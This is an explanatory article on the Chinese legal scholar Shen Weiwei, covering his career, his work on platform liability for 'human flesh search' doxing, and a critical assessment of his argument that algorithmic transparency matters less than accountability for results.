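# Shen Weiwei (沈伟伟): career and work on internet law and algorithm regulation

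## Who is Shen Weiwei, and where has Shen studied, taught and published?

Shen Weiwei (沈伟伟) is a Chinese legal scholar who works on internet law, constitutional law and the regulation of algorithms, the automated procedures that companies and public bodies use to rank, score, filter and decide. He is an associate professor at the law school of the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL) in Beijing. Readers of AI governance are most likely to know him from his article *算法透明原则的迷思* ("The Myth of the Algorithmic Transparency Principle"), published in the Chinese journal *Global Law Review* in 2019. He argues there that forcing people to disclose their algorithms is often neither feasible nor necessary, and that it is better for the law to hold them accountable for the results.

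By then Shen had been translating and writing about the internet for ten years. Much of that work concerned the older problem of who should be responsible when people harm one another online.

### Education and posts

The Oxford Faculty of Law's profile, *Weiwei Shen*, gives the fullest account of Shen's career. Shen began his legal education at Tsinghua University in Beijing, then worked on international arbitration, the private settlement of cross-border disputes, at a US law firm. An interest in law and technology took him to the Oxford Internet Institute, a department of the University of Oxford, and then to the University of Pennsylvania. He has also been a visiting scholar at the National University of Singapore's law faculty. *Dr Weiwei Shen*, a page from his former Oxford college, Kellogg, lists a JM (Juris Master, a professional master's degree in law) from Tsinghua, an MSc from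 Oxford, and an LLM and an SJD (a research doctorate in law) from Pennsylvania.

According to Penn Law's student profile, *Weiwei Shen*, Shen was a Dean's Scholar for 2011–12 and took the LLM with distinction. He had already been a founding editor of the *Tsinghua China Law Review* and international editor of the *University of Pennsylvania Journal of International Law*. He was also the student representative on Pennsylvania's privacy committee. The profile lists his research interests as constitutional law, privacy law and internet law, which still fit his work today.

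The author's note in Shen's *Online Privacy and Online Speech* (2017), an article in a Pennsylvania law review, describes him as an SJD student, and the footnotes cite web pages he last visited on 22 November 2016. He had become an associate professor at CUPL by the sixth issue of *Global Law Review* for 2019. The Oxford and Pennsylvania profiles don't give years for his Tsinghua and Oxford degrees, doctorate, arbitration job, stay in Singapore or appointment at CUPL.

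Shen Weiwei teaches at CUPL, not at Tsinghua, where he studied and helped to found a journal, and whose press published his first translation. He is also a different person from Shen Weixing, a former dean of Tsinghua's law school who, according to Tsinghua University's *SHEN Weixing*, directs its Institute for Studies on AI and Law. A third scholar, Shen Wei, works on international economic law and financial regulation, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University Law School's *Shen Wei*.

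Shen directs the Center for Legal Studies on Big Data and Artificial Intelligence at CUPL and is a deputy director in the Department of Constitutional Law. He has also held a visiting post at Oxford's Centre for Socio-Legal Studies, along with a visiting fellowship at Kellogg College. The college still listed the fellowship in July 2026, and neither the college nor Oxford's law faculty gives an end date. During the visit, the faculty announced his lecture *Revisiting AI Justice in China*, on why China turned to AI justice and the risks that come with it.

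### Publications

| Year | Work | Shen's part | Where it appeared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2009 | Lawrence Lessig, *Code 2.0*, in Chinese | Translator, with Li Xu | Tsinghua University Press |
| 2016 (online 2017) | *Online Privacy and Online Speech* | Author | *University of Pennsylvania Asian Law Review*, vol. 12 |
| No date given | *Balancing Cost-effectiveness and Free Speech: A Theory of Online Infringement Regulation* | Author | Doctoral dissertation, University of Pennsylvania |
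| 2019 | Joshua Kroll and others, *Accountable Algorithms*, in Chinese | Translator, with Xue Di | *地方立法研究*, a journal on local legislation, no. 4 |
| 2019 | *算法透明原则的迷思* | Author | *Global Law Review*, no. 6 |
| 2024 | *The Myth of Internet Regulation* | Author | Book |
| 2025 | *Introduction to Internet Regulation Law* | Author | Book |

The Oxford Faculty of Law gives only the English title of the 2024 book, with no publisher or summary, and the lecture announcement does the same for the 2025 book. The 2024 book's title includes the word "myth", as does the Chinese title of the 2019 article (迷思). This suggests that the book extends the article's scepticism to internet regulation in general, but this is a guess. The faculty also credits Shen with articles on cyber sovereignty (a state's claim to govern the internet within its borders), online courts and online cultural production, and with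 work on law and literature.

### Code as regulation

The translation of *Code 2.0* came first, and much of Shen's later writing draws on the book's main idea. Lawrence Lessig, an American law professor, published *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* in 1999 and a revised edition, the one Shen and Li translated, in 2006. Lessig describes four constraints on what a person does: law, social norms, the market and architecture. Social norms work through other people's open disapproval, and the market works through prices. Architecture is the way somebody has built the place in which the person acts. For example, a locked door keeps people out whether or not a statute forbids them to enter, and even if they have never heard of the statute.

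Online, the architecture is software. A password screen or a music file that will not copy constrains users much as a legal rule would, except that no legislature voted for it and nobody can argue with it before it takes effect. This is why Lessig says that "code is law". For lawyers, the practical consequence is that a government can try to change what users do indirectly, by putting pressure on the people who write the code.

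Both parts of this idea appear in *Online Privacy and Online Speech*. Shen observes that the engineers who designed what became the internet chose to leave out any layer that identifies users. That choice made most online speech anonymous, so people defamed by strangers online struggle to find anyone to sue. China and South Korea have tried to change the architecture by law, requiring users to register under their real names, but Shen argues that users can always find technical ways around these rules. He is more hopeful about copyright. Citing another of Lessig's books, he argues that the US Congress gave internet companies a reason to take down infringing material, and that the companies went on to develop digital watermarks, fingerprinting and copy controls.

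Other Chinese scholars have taken this body of theory in different directions. In *重新发现社会规范* ("Rediscovering Social Norms"), Dai Xin (2019) noted how much Chinese internet policy relies on a growing supply of formal law, under the slogan that the internet is no place outside the law, and argued that scholars had neglected the role of social norms in governing it. Hu Ling's 2024 book on digital architecture and law, *数字架构与法律*, departs further from Lessig. According to Nishant Dilip Sharma's review, Hu replaces Lessig's focus on citizens' rights with a historical materialist account, in which the large platforms own the infrastructure and appropriate their users' labour and data. Shen stays closer to Lessig than Hu does. At least in his work on privacy, he asks which individual right should prevail and which party can protect it at the lowest cost.

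### Privacy, speech and the liability of platforms

*Online Privacy and Online Speech* deals with what Chinese internet users call the human flesh search engine (*renrou sousuo yinqing*). The "engine" is a crowd of users on a public forum who pool what they know or can find about a target and post the person's name, telephone number, address, employer and photographs. Public humiliation often follows, and sometimes physical assault. Americans call a similar practice doxing. Shen traces the Chinese expression to 2001, when a man posted a picture of a young woman, supposedly his girlfriend, on the forum mop.com, and suspicious readers worked out that she was a model. He grants that the method can be useful. It has reunited families after natural disasters, and in 2012 users targeted an official, Yang Dacai, who had worn a luxury watch to a disaster inspection and later received a fourteen-year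 sentence for bribery.

Shen attributes the spread of the practice in China partly to press regulation, which pushes controversy onto bulletin boards, and to limits on political discussion, which leave private morals, above all marriage and family, as a subject on which people can vent freely. He compares the result to the big-character posters of the Cultural Revolution, with ethics in place of politics. This part of his explanation is persuasive. His contrast between a collectivist China and an individualist United States is weaker, because it rests on broad cross-cultural studies and is hard to reconcile with Gamergate, the mass harassment of women in the American games industry, which Shen himself cites as the best-known case of doxing.

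His main example is the Wang Fei case, the landmark Chinese lawsuit on the subject. Users had spread harmful information about Wang, a private individual, and the crowd also blamed his brother and parents. The defendants included Tianya, which ran a bulletin board where users posted the material, and Daqi, a commercial news site that compiled a column on the affair. Shen examines how the claims would fare under American law and what Chinese lawmakers could learn from that.

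Shen argues that privacy should outweigh free speech when the speech is about a private individual and a matter of private concern. Speech about officials or public affairs remains protected, which is why he reaches different conclusions about the Yang Dacai and Wang Fei searches.

Suing the people who posted the material is nearly hopeless, because most are anonymous and some live abroad. Shen calls them "effectively liability-proof". The companies that host the material are easy to find, have money, and can watch for abuse at lower cost than a victim or a court can. He would therefore apply the law to these companies, but must still choose how strict to make it.

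American law is very lenient toward online services. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 statute, protects them from most liability for what other people post. The leading case is *Zeran v. America Online*, decided by a federal appeals court in 1997. A hoax on AOL had publicized Kenneth Zeran's telephone number, and he received many death threats. Zeran argued that AOL had a duty to remove the posts promptly once it knew of the hoax. The court disagreed. It reasoned that AOL carried a huge number of messages, and if every complaint created a risk of liability, the company would have to investigate each one, make a legal judgment and decide immediately whether to keep the post. Services might respond by restricting what people could say. Shen applies the statute's three-part test and concludes that Tianya would escape liability because it only provided the board, while Daqi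 would not because it had produced content of its own, including interviews and a summary of the online criticism.

Shen thinks this is too generous to the host. He recommends notice-based liability for China, which would make a service liable if it fails to act after somebody tells it about unlawful material.

- Congress passed Section 230 to protect a young industry. The industry has since grown rich, and it already screens for copyright infringement.
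- Immunity rewards passivity. A company that faces no liability has little reason to spend money on tools for detecting or reporting abuse, and copyright law shows what companies will build when they do face it.
- Many services moderate anyway, because users prefer a forum without abuse. Tianya's user agreement banned libel and rumours, and the company used both staff and software to screen posts.
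- Without a claim against the host, the victim in practice has no claim at all.

The obvious objection to a duty to remove private gossip is collateral censorship, because a company that can be sued for leaving a post up but not for deleting it will delete on demand. Shen replies that critics underestimate the companies' business model, and he has a point, since a forum that deletes everything loses its users. But a forum loses almost nothing by deleting one post, and a lawsuit may be expensive. The American copyright system that he holds up as a model has drawn complaints about wrongful takedowns for years. His use of Tianya raises another problem, because he says openly that the company's monitoring grew partly out of political speech control. The same staff and software that remove political speech would also remove private gossip, so keeping the rule to private matters depends on those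 people drawing the line where Shen does.

*A Single Spark Can Start a Prairie Fire*, published the same year (2017), takes nearly the opposite view. It describes every human flesh search as a mass movement of free speech that gives millions of ordinary Chinese citizens a chance to express themselves and could help to create a more democratic culture. It argues that existing libel and privacy law already deals with the abuses, so there is no need to make a scapegoat of the whole practice. Both articles accept that some searches do harm, but they disagree about whether existing remedies reach the people responsible. Shen's point about anonymity is hard to answer here, because libel law is of little use to someone who cannot identify the libeller. The case for a wider democratic benefit is strongest for searches aimed at officials, but Shen's proposal is directed at searches for private individuals.

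The dissertation's title, *Balancing Cost-effectiveness and Free Speech*, pairs the same two considerations. In the article, Shen calls notice-based liability "cost-effective" and recommends it on practical grounds, as the rule that gives victims a remedy at a price companies can bear. It is a form of ex post regulation, which applies after harm has occurred, but he expects much of its benefit to come earlier, because companies that fear liability will build filters in advance.

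### From platforms to algorithms

In 2019 Shen turned to algorithms, again starting with a translation. He and Xue Di translated *Accountable Algorithms*, a 2017 article in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review* by Joshua Kroll and six co-authors, and published the Chinese version in the fourth issue of *地方立法研究* for 2019. *Accountable Algorithms* proposes technical ways to check that a computer system has followed its rules without requiring its owner to publish everything. In his own article, Shen soon quoted its observation that people may doubt whether a published rule was really the one that decided their case.

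That article's footnotes also cite *Code 2.0*, but less favorably. Some scholars believe that disclosing an algorithm is enough to let people understand it. Shen grants that this was at least debatable when the technology was simpler, and cites fourteen pages of the Lessig translation he had helped make ten years earlier for that point. He finds it hard to understand how anyone could still believe it in 2019.

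## Why does Shen think that disclosing an algorithm is often neither feasible nor useful?

Shen wrote *算法透明原则的迷思* to challenge a view he saw among Chinese scholars, that making an algorithm transparent lets people understand it and then fix its problems. He finds this optimism in articles by Zhang Endian, Gao Xueqiang, Liu Youhua and Zhang Shuling, and says he would like to pour cold water on it. He gives page numbers but no quotations, so it is hard to tell from his article whether all four held the view in such a simple form.

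Others also had doubts about disclosure. Xu Feng (2019), writing about automated investment advice in *人工智能算法黑箱的法律规制*, argued that absolute transparency does not exist and that disclosure is the exception rather than the rule. Outside China, Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, had already set out ten limits of transparency as an ideal. Shen asks separately whether the law can demand disclosure at all and whether disclosure would help if it did.

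Shen's claims that disclosure is often neither feasible nor useful both depend on what he means by disclosure. He defines the algorithmic transparency principle as an ex ante rule, which applies before any harm occurs. It requires whoever designs or uses an algorithm to disclose its elements, including the source code (the instructions as programmers write them), the input data and the output results. The rule covers companies as well as public bodies. Frank Pasquale, the American law professor who wrote *The Black Box Society*, uses "transparency" more broadly, for a mixture of published code, expert analysis and audits. Shen grants that this broader meaning gives Pasquale's theory more explanatory power, but complains that it blurs the line between transparency and other kinds of regulation.

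The narrow definition makes the argument clearer, but it also makes the opposing view easier to criticize. Even if publishing source code does little good, that doesn't count against someone who wants code, analysis and audits together. Shen acknowledges that Pasquale never relied on disclosure alone.

### Conflicts with security, order and private rights

Shen argues that a general duty to disclose algorithms is often not feasible because it would conflict with other interests the law protects. He starts with national security. Most international airports use software to pick some passengers for extra checks. If the software were disclosed because the public suspected it of singling out one group, terrorists could use the disclosure to plan around the criteria or work out how many attempts they would need to get somebody through. Shen also imagines a missile test in which the guidance algorithm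 fails and the missile veers off course, killing people on the ground. He accepts that a public demand to see the guidance code might be entirely fair, but expects security law to block it.

The airport example is weaker than it looks. If the selection is truly random, a terrorist who reads the program can learn the odds of being picked but not who will be picked. Secrecy matters more when the program selects passengers by particular traits, which is also when they have the most reason to suspect discrimination.

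By social order, Shen mostly means protection against people gaming the algorithm. A candidate who knows how a computerized language test awards marks can write for the scoring program without knowing the language any better. His best example is Google, which once published the ranking criteria of PageRank, its early method for ordering search results. The operators of content farms, phishing sites and other low-quality pages used the information to raise their rankings. Google then disclosed less and less, and secretly changed the criteria it had already published. Shen concludes that this secrecy came to guarantee the public decent search results.

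Disclosure conflicts with private rights because algorithms used in lending, credit scoring and medicine contain or process personal data, and because companies treat the algorithms as property. Shen says that financial firms resist disclosure by invoking customers' privacy, trade secrets, copyright, patents and even trademarks. Trade secrecy is the serious obstacle among these, while patents are an odd reason to resist disclosure, since an inventor has to publish the invention to get one.

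Shen makes an exception for voting machines, where he thinks disclosure is feasible. After the disputed US presidential election of 2000, Congress promoted electronic machines, and voters began to ask whether the machines recorded and reported their votes correctly. The only danger he sees in publishing the code is that it might help someone break in, and technical safeguards and supervision can limit that. He explains in a footnote that a test candidate can change an answer to suit the scoring program, but a voter who has read the code still has only one vote. Considering what people could do with the information is a more useful test than the three headings.

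Shen has shown that disclosure cannot be a universal rule. However, in his abstract he makes the stronger claim that transparency is "usually" neither feasible nor necessary, and a few chosen examples cannot establish how often the conflicts arise.

### Disclosure to a few people

All three conflicts are much milder if the algorithm is disclosed to an auditor instead of the public. In 2017 the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, published seven principles for algorithms, one of which allows disclosure only to qualified and authorized people when there are concerns about privacy, trade secrets or gaming. Shen replies in one sentence that this can ease the tension but cannot fundamentally resolve every conflict, and he gives no example of a conflict that would remain.

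Shen's own examples mostly support auditing. An inspector could examine the airport's selection program without telling terrorists anything, and an outside expert could check Google's rankings without helping content farms. Chesterman's *AI's “Black Box” Problem* distinguishes three kinds of opacity. When a system is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, a court can order disclosure. When it is opaque because it is complicated, experts can help. Some systems are opaque by nature, and these may need new forms of explanation, or people may have to accept that some decisions have no explanation, or decide that a machine should not make them. Shen's feasibility argument is almost entirely about systems whose owners keep them secret.

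*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), which Shen helped to translate, describes several ways to check an algorithm without showing it to anyone. With a cryptographic commitment, an organization fixes its rule in advance by publishing a coded string that matches the rule but reveals nothing about it. With a zero-knowledge proof, it can later show that a particular decision followed from that rule, still without revealing it. Shen lists both tools in a footnote but sets them aside as outside his subject.

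Limited disclosure has its own problems. Auditors can leak, and everyone else has to trust them. An inspector with a military security clearance may not reassure the families of people killed by a missile. *Transparency's AI Problem*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that technical checks are essential but don't give the public the voice in policy that open-government law was meant to provide. Still, Shen's feasibility argument is strong against disclosure to everyone but fairly weak against disclosure to a few. Cui Dong and Xia Yupei (2024) take a similar position in *算法透明的困境及规制路径研究*, where they call complete transparency unrealistic and unreasonable and defend limited disclosure suited to the setting.

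### From disclosure to understanding

Shen then supposes that the law has overcome these obstacles and someone has obtained the algorithm. He argues that this person may still not understand it, and describes four gaps between disclosure and knowability.

Most judges, jurors, officials and members of the public can't understand source code. Shen accepts that experts can interpret it for them, at some cost and with some risk of error. Courts already accept both in cases about medicine or engineering, so this lack of skill alone is a weak argument against disclosure.

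Experts also struggle to understand complex algorithms. They usually divide a system into modules, explain each one, and combine the explanations. Shen points out that modules can interact in ways nobody predicted, especially when a program relies on other companies' cloud services, and that this method works well only if the designers planned for it from the start.

Shen cites Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, to show that even a simple algorithm can be unknowable. The theorem concerns properties of the outputs a program gives for its inputs, such as "never outputs zero". Rice proved that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

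The proof shows that such a procedure could also determine whether any given program will ever finish running, which Alan Turing had already proved no procedure can do. Suppose a program that runs forever without output lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Let Q be a program that has the property. To find out whether a program M finishes on a given input, one can build a new program that first runs M on that input and then, if M finishes, behaves exactly like Q. The new program has the property if M finishes and lacks it otherwise, so a procedure that could always detect the property could also determine whether M finishes.

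Shen writes that Rice proved a certain class of algorithms to be unknowable, but Rice's theorem identifies no such class. It rules out any single method that works for every program, but people can still prove things about a particular program, as engineers do when they verify software. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, acknowledges that mathematical limits can make some software impossible to examine, but notes that designers can build systems that avoid these limits. Desai, in the slides *Algorithms and the Law*, makes a similar point about the related problem of detecting crashes. No tool can find every possible crash in every program, but this is "Not a Free Pass". The limit also applies equally to an auditor testing a secret program and a member of the public reading a published one, so it gives no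 reason to prefer secrecy.

Machine learning gives Shen a better argument. An engineer writes the decision rule in a conventional program, but a machine-learning system derives its rule from data, so the source code may show only how the system learned. Kroll and colleagues had already made this point. Shen adds that a system may keep learning, so that the disclosed version is out of date by the time anyone reads it. His examples are advertising that responds to each click and Spamhaus, a blacklist of addresses that send junk mail.

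But a company can save a dated copy of a changing model, along with the inputs it received, and an investigator can study the copy that made the disputed decision. Spamhaus is also a poor example, because a list of blocked addresses is easy to read. Shen needs an example of a system whose rule nobody can read even when the system isn't changing.

AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, comes closer. Its engineers were amateurs at the game, yet it beat the best players in the world. Shen argues that the engineers could not have explained each of its moves, because if they had really understood the moves, they could have been champions themselves. But a person can understand a move without being able to find it, just as many people can follow a proof they could never have discovered.

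Research since then has partly closed this gap. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted chess concepts from a successor to AlphaGo and taught them to four grandmasters, who got better at solving positions that used them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published the same year, Anthropic researchers traced some of the steps one of the company's language models took to produce its answers. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That is much more than Shen's article would lead a reader to expect, but it would not be enough for a court that needed to explain one particular decision.

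The last gap is disclosure that buries the important facts under irrelevant ones. Shen compares it to a company that hands its auditors tens of thousands of documents so that they will miss the few that matter. Pasquale had already called this tactic obfuscation. The problem is real, but it calls for better rules on what to disclose and in what form. Yoo (2024), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI*, also considers narrow disclosure inadequate but reaches the opposite conclusion from Shen. Yoo argues that if an algorithm's variables and their weights reveal too little, a transparency rule should also cover other matters, such as the training data.

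### When people understand the algorithm and it still fails

Finally, Shen argues that disclosure may fail to prevent harm even when experts can understand the code. He gives three reasons, but his examples vary greatly in quality.

One reason is that a flaw can escape notice even when the code is public. Heartbleed was a security flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used program for encrypting internet traffic. Anyone could read the code, but the flaw was discovered two years after the faulty code was written. This is good evidence against the open-source saying, which Shen quotes elsewhere in the article, that no bug can hide from enough eyes. It does not show that disclosure was useless, because Shen does not compare Heartbleed with how long similar flaws last in secret code.

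The example is also dated, because by 2026 people were using AI models to find large numbers of software flaws. Publishing code is more useful when anyone can have an AI search it for flaws, although attackers can do so too. But a company can run the same search on its secret code, so finding flaws faster does not by itself require publication.

Shen's next reason is that engineers cannot fully predict how a program will interact with its surroundings. Flight-control software, for instance, responds to wind, speed and the angle of the aircraft. He says that two then-recent Boeing crashes prove that transparency could not have prevented such failures. The crashes don't prove this, because the software was not transparent to the pilots, who most needed to know about it. An Jincheng (2023), in *算法透明层次论*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same crashes, pointing out that the pilots' manual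 never mentioned MCAS, the automatic system that caused the crashes. Publishing the source code might not have helped the pilots much, but they needed to be told that the system existed and what it would do, which is also a form of disclosure.

Finally, reading an algorithm's code can't reveal problems that arise when people use it. Shen gives the example of breath tests for alcohol. The formula inside the device may be public and correct, but the sensor may be worn out, or the officer may make a mistake, take a bribe or use the device differently on people of different races.

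Shen's other example, *State v. Loomis*, is a mistake. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. It rated Loomis as high risk, and the judge cited the risk assessment among the reasons for refusing probation. According to Shen, Loomis argued in a court filing that, however transparent COMPAS might be, he would still doubt whether the published rule had really been used to decide his case.

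Loomis objected to COMPAS because it had no published rule. His lawyer, Rosenberg (2015), argued in *Brief of Defendant-Appellant* that the developer's claim of trade secrecy prevented Loomis from testing how the program weighed its factors, and called the use of COMPAS at sentencing "a secret non-transparent process". The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) recorded the argument in the same terms. His petition to the US Supreme Court again began with the program's proprietary nature, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*. The court declined to hear the case in June 2017.

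The doubt that Shen attributes to Loomis comes from Kroll and colleagues, whom he quotes just before. They were writing about decisions in general, and had in mind people such as an air traveller who wonders whether an official picked them on a whim. Shen seems to have applied their point to the wrong case. Earlier in the article, he correctly used *Loomis* as an example of a company relying on trade secrecy.

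The case partly supports Shen, though not for the reason he gives. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence without ordering disclosure. It reasoned that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge and could check the 21 questions and answers about his record, even if he could not see how the program turned them into scores. But the court also restricted how judges may use the scores. They may not treat a score as the determining factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, and every report must include a warning to the judge that the method is secret, that nobody has validated it for Wisconsin's population, and that some studies have raised questions about bias against minorities.

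One study the court discussed was an analysis by the news organization ProPublica of 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. It found that black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly rated as higher risk by COMPAS, a finding that the developer disputes. ProPublica compared scores with what happened later and didn't need the secret formula, which is the kind of check on results that Shen prefers to disclosure. But someone had to disclose the scores, and Shen's own definition of transparency includes disclosing output results.

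### An Jincheng's layered theory

An, then a lecturer at Shen's university, gives the fullest reply. An cites Shen twice, for the view that transparency does very little and for the view that other mechanisms can replace it. An overstates the first view, since Shen gives transparency a supporting role. An cites another scholar, Chen Jinghui, for the claim that transparency is technically impossible, but An's reply to that claim also applies to Shen's section on machine learning.

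On the technical side, An answers that some models were never black boxes. Linear regression, which predicts a result by fitting a line to data, is part of Chinese high-school mathematics. For more opaque models, researchers have developed ways to explain decisions after the fact. One is to change a single detail of a rejected credit-card application and see whether the system now accepts it, which shows the applicant what made the difference without explaining the whole model. An adds that researchers can partly predict the behaviour of even those systems that keep learning, by training a simpler imitation or inferring the system's goals.

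These methods reveal part of how a model works. But explanations made after the fact often only approximate the model, and they can be wrong. Kroll warns that they may become "just-so" stories that make a faulty system look sound. An's examples refute the claim that machine learning is unknowable in general, but a person who receives an explanation still needs a way to check that it is true.

An also argues that transparency matters in itself. If it were only a tool for proving wrongdoing or improving software, a better tool could replace it, as Shen says. But according to An, people subject to automated decisions need to know how those systems treat them to make rational choices, trust the systems for good reasons and keep their dignity. For example, a borrower whom a bank's algorithm rejects without explanation cannot contest the decision or do anything to change the next one.

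An adds that exposure restrains companies even when the law cannot. The press reported that the delivery platform Meituan's algorithm was setting delivery times that put pressure on its riders and endangered traffic. Meituan would have been hard to hold legally liable, but it disclosed and changed the algorithm to protect its reputation. The case shows the power of publicity, but it is weaker support for a duty to disclose, since journalists had exposed the problem first.

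An then sorts disclosure duties into three layers according to how strictly the law should enforce them. The strictest is the duty to tell people that an algorithm is making a decision about them, which requires no difficult technology. Individual explanations, filings with regulators and audits belong in the middle layer, where the law should fix the procedure but allow flexibility in the technical content. Publishing source code belongs in the weakest layer, where companies should either do it or explain why they have not. An argues that ordinary people can't read code, that it may contain trade secrets, and that publishing it invites people to game the algorithm.

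Shen gives the same reasons, so the two scholars hardly disagree about transparency in his narrow sense. They do disagree about whether a person is owed an explanation even when nobody needs it to establish liability. Shen names the right to know as one of transparency's two traditional benefits, but later discounts it, partly because companies develop most algorithms and the traditional argument was about limiting government. This is a weak reply to the rejected borrower, who has the same reasons for wanting an explanation whether the lender is private or public.

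## What would Shen rely on instead, and what has Chinese law done?

Shen would rely mainly on ex post regulation, above all algorithmic accountability, and keep transparency as an aid. *算法透明原则的迷思* compares ex post regulation to Sherlock Holmes and transparency to Dr Watson, whose work on the facts sometimes helps Holmes. Shen argues that the people who design, run or use an algorithm should answer for what it does, even if nobody can fully explain how it works.

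### What engineers recommend

Shen first draws support from the seven principles that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) published in 2017. They cover awareness of possible bias and harm, ways to question decisions and obtain redress, accountability, explanation, the origin of the data, auditability, and testing. Shen classes all of them as broadly ex post, except for the principle on data and part of the one on awareness. He reasons that engineers usually care more than lawyers about technical detail, so if even they don't make transparency central, it must be either very hard to achieve or not enough to solve the problem.

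The accountability principle fits his reading best, because it holds an institution responsible for its algorithm's decisions even when the institution cannot explain them. Redress also fits. Auditability is harder to classify, because an auditor can examine a disputed decision only if someone began keeping the model, the data and the result before anyone complained. A company can test a system before releasing it, and the ACM wants companies to publish the results. An explanation comes after the decision but is also a kind of disclosure. The title *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* suggests that the engineers did not see transparency and accountability as opposed.

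### From Napster to Grokster

Shen's main example of successful ex post regulation is the American response to peer-to-peer file sharing, in which users' computers send files directly to one another. The technique is an efficient way to move files, but people soon used it to swap pirated music and films. The entertainment industry went to court, where American law offered several ways to hold a company liable for its users' actions. Contributory liability covers companies that knowingly help others infringe copyright, and vicarious liability covers those that profit from infringement they could have stopped.

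Napster, which lost in a federal appeals court in 2001, kept a central index of the songs on its users' computers. Later services had no central index, which for a time helped them in court. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), however, the Supreme Court held that a company that distributes software to promote infringement is liable for the resulting infringement. Shen concludes that judges no longer cared whether a service had a central server, only whether the company was legally responsible for the infringement. Knowing how the software worked might help to establish the facts, but it did not determine liability.

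The cases support Shen on source code, which nobody had to publish, but they give less support for doing without disclosure altogether. In *Grokster*, much of the evidence of the companies' intentions came from their own internal documents, which the other side obtained through the lawsuit. A service's design also still mattered. In the *Aimster* case of 2003, which Shen also cites, the service encrypted its users' transfers and said it could not know what they were copying. The appeals court treated this as deliberate blindness and held it against the company.

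The victims were also unusually well placed to sue. A record company can find its own songs on a file-sharing service and can afford years of litigation, while a job applicant whom an algorithm ranks too low may never find out. Shen partly credits streaming services for the decline in piracy, because they made legal copies so cheap and convenient that illegal ones were no longer worth the risk. That fits his view that the technical details mattered little, but it also means that liability alone did less than the example first suggests.

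### The cost of preventing harm

In a more general argument, Shen cites Steven Shavell, an American scholar of law and economics, and writes that lawmakers tend to choose prevention when it costs less than the harm. He thinks disclosure usually fails this test, because understanding a machine-learning system is expensive and may achieve nothing. The field was also moving toward algorithms that are harder to understand: the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, had just gone to researchers in deep learning. Once harm has occurred, a court can look at what somebody did and what followed, and can assign liability without settling every technical question.

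Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 lenders use scoring programs and that disclosing each program in a useful form costs ¥1 million, or ¥100 million in all. If five programs are faulty and each would cause ¥10 million of harm, disclosure can save at most ¥50 million, so waiting and making the five lenders pay is cheaper, leaving legal costs aside. If each faulty program would cause ¥40 million of harm, disclosure is worth its cost if it prevents more than half of the ¥200 million total.

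Shen gives no figures and says he has no room for a detailed analysis. He insists that even when the harm would be very costly, as in a plane crash, disclosure is not necessarily the better choice. He is right about disclosure, since it might not prevent the crash. But he then extends the argument to ex ante regulation in general, which includes much cheaper measures. Keeping a log of decisions, or testing a program for bias before release, might easily be worth the cost even where publishing the program is not.

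### Calo, Balkin and the nature of robots

Shen finds a deeper version of the same choice in a dispute between two American law professors. In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), Ryan Calo asked which qualities of robots make them a new problem for the law, and pointed to their ability to act physically on the world, their tendency to behave in ways nobody planned, and people's habit of treating them as social beings. Jack Balkin replied in *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015) that lawyers should pay less attention to the technology itself, because people keep finding new ways to use it and get around it. In Shen's account, Balkin thinks what matters is how people use a technology and how this changes relations between them, especially who has power over whom. His title alludes to an essay by Oliver Wendell Holmes, the American judge who urged lawyers to understand law through its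 effects in society.

Shen calls Calo's approach essentialist and Balkin's pragmatist, and he sides with Balkin. A regulator who demands transparency wants to know what an algorithm is before deciding what to do about it, while one who relies on accountability looks at what the algorithm does to people. Shen worries that lawyers who concentrate on the code will exaggerate what they only half understand and leave engineers to settle questions lawyers are trained to answer, such as who owed whom a duty of care and what caused the harm.

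This is good advice for lawyers, who can ask whether a bank rejects women more often than equally creditworthy men without learning how its program was written. But the two labels do not match the two kinds of regulation as neatly as Shen suggests. A rejected borrower who asks for reasons wants to know where she stands with the bank and may not care about the nature of its software. A consistent pragmatist would also judge disclosure by its effects in each setting, as Shen does when he accepts it for voting machines.

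### Four cases and four tools

Returning to some of his earlier examples, Shen would not disclose the airport's program for selecting passengers or the missile's guidance code, but would hold people accountable afterwards. He also considers disclosure unnecessary for accidents involving automatic flight control, where he again prefers accountability, and for faulty breath tests, where he recommends an audit afterwards.

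The answer for breath tests is convincing, because an auditor can inspect the sensor and the maintenance records. The airport case is more difficult, because a passenger cannot tell from one extra search whether the program discriminates. To prove discrimination, the passenger would need to know how often the program picked people from different groups. The airport holds those figures, and Shen does not say how the passenger would get them.

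In a footnote, Shen lists four technical tools from *Accountable Algorithms*, which may be part of what Shen would rely on instead. Two are the cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs described earlier, which let outsiders check that an organization followed a secret rule. Software verification uses mathematical analysis or testing to check that a program meets its specification. A fair random choice is a lottery that outsiders can check for rigging.

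Shen adds that ex post regulation may push companies to develop such tools. But a company has to make a commitment before it decides a case, so it cannot produce one after being sued. The law can therefore use these tools to hold people accountable only if it requires some of them in advance.

### Victims who cannot prove their case

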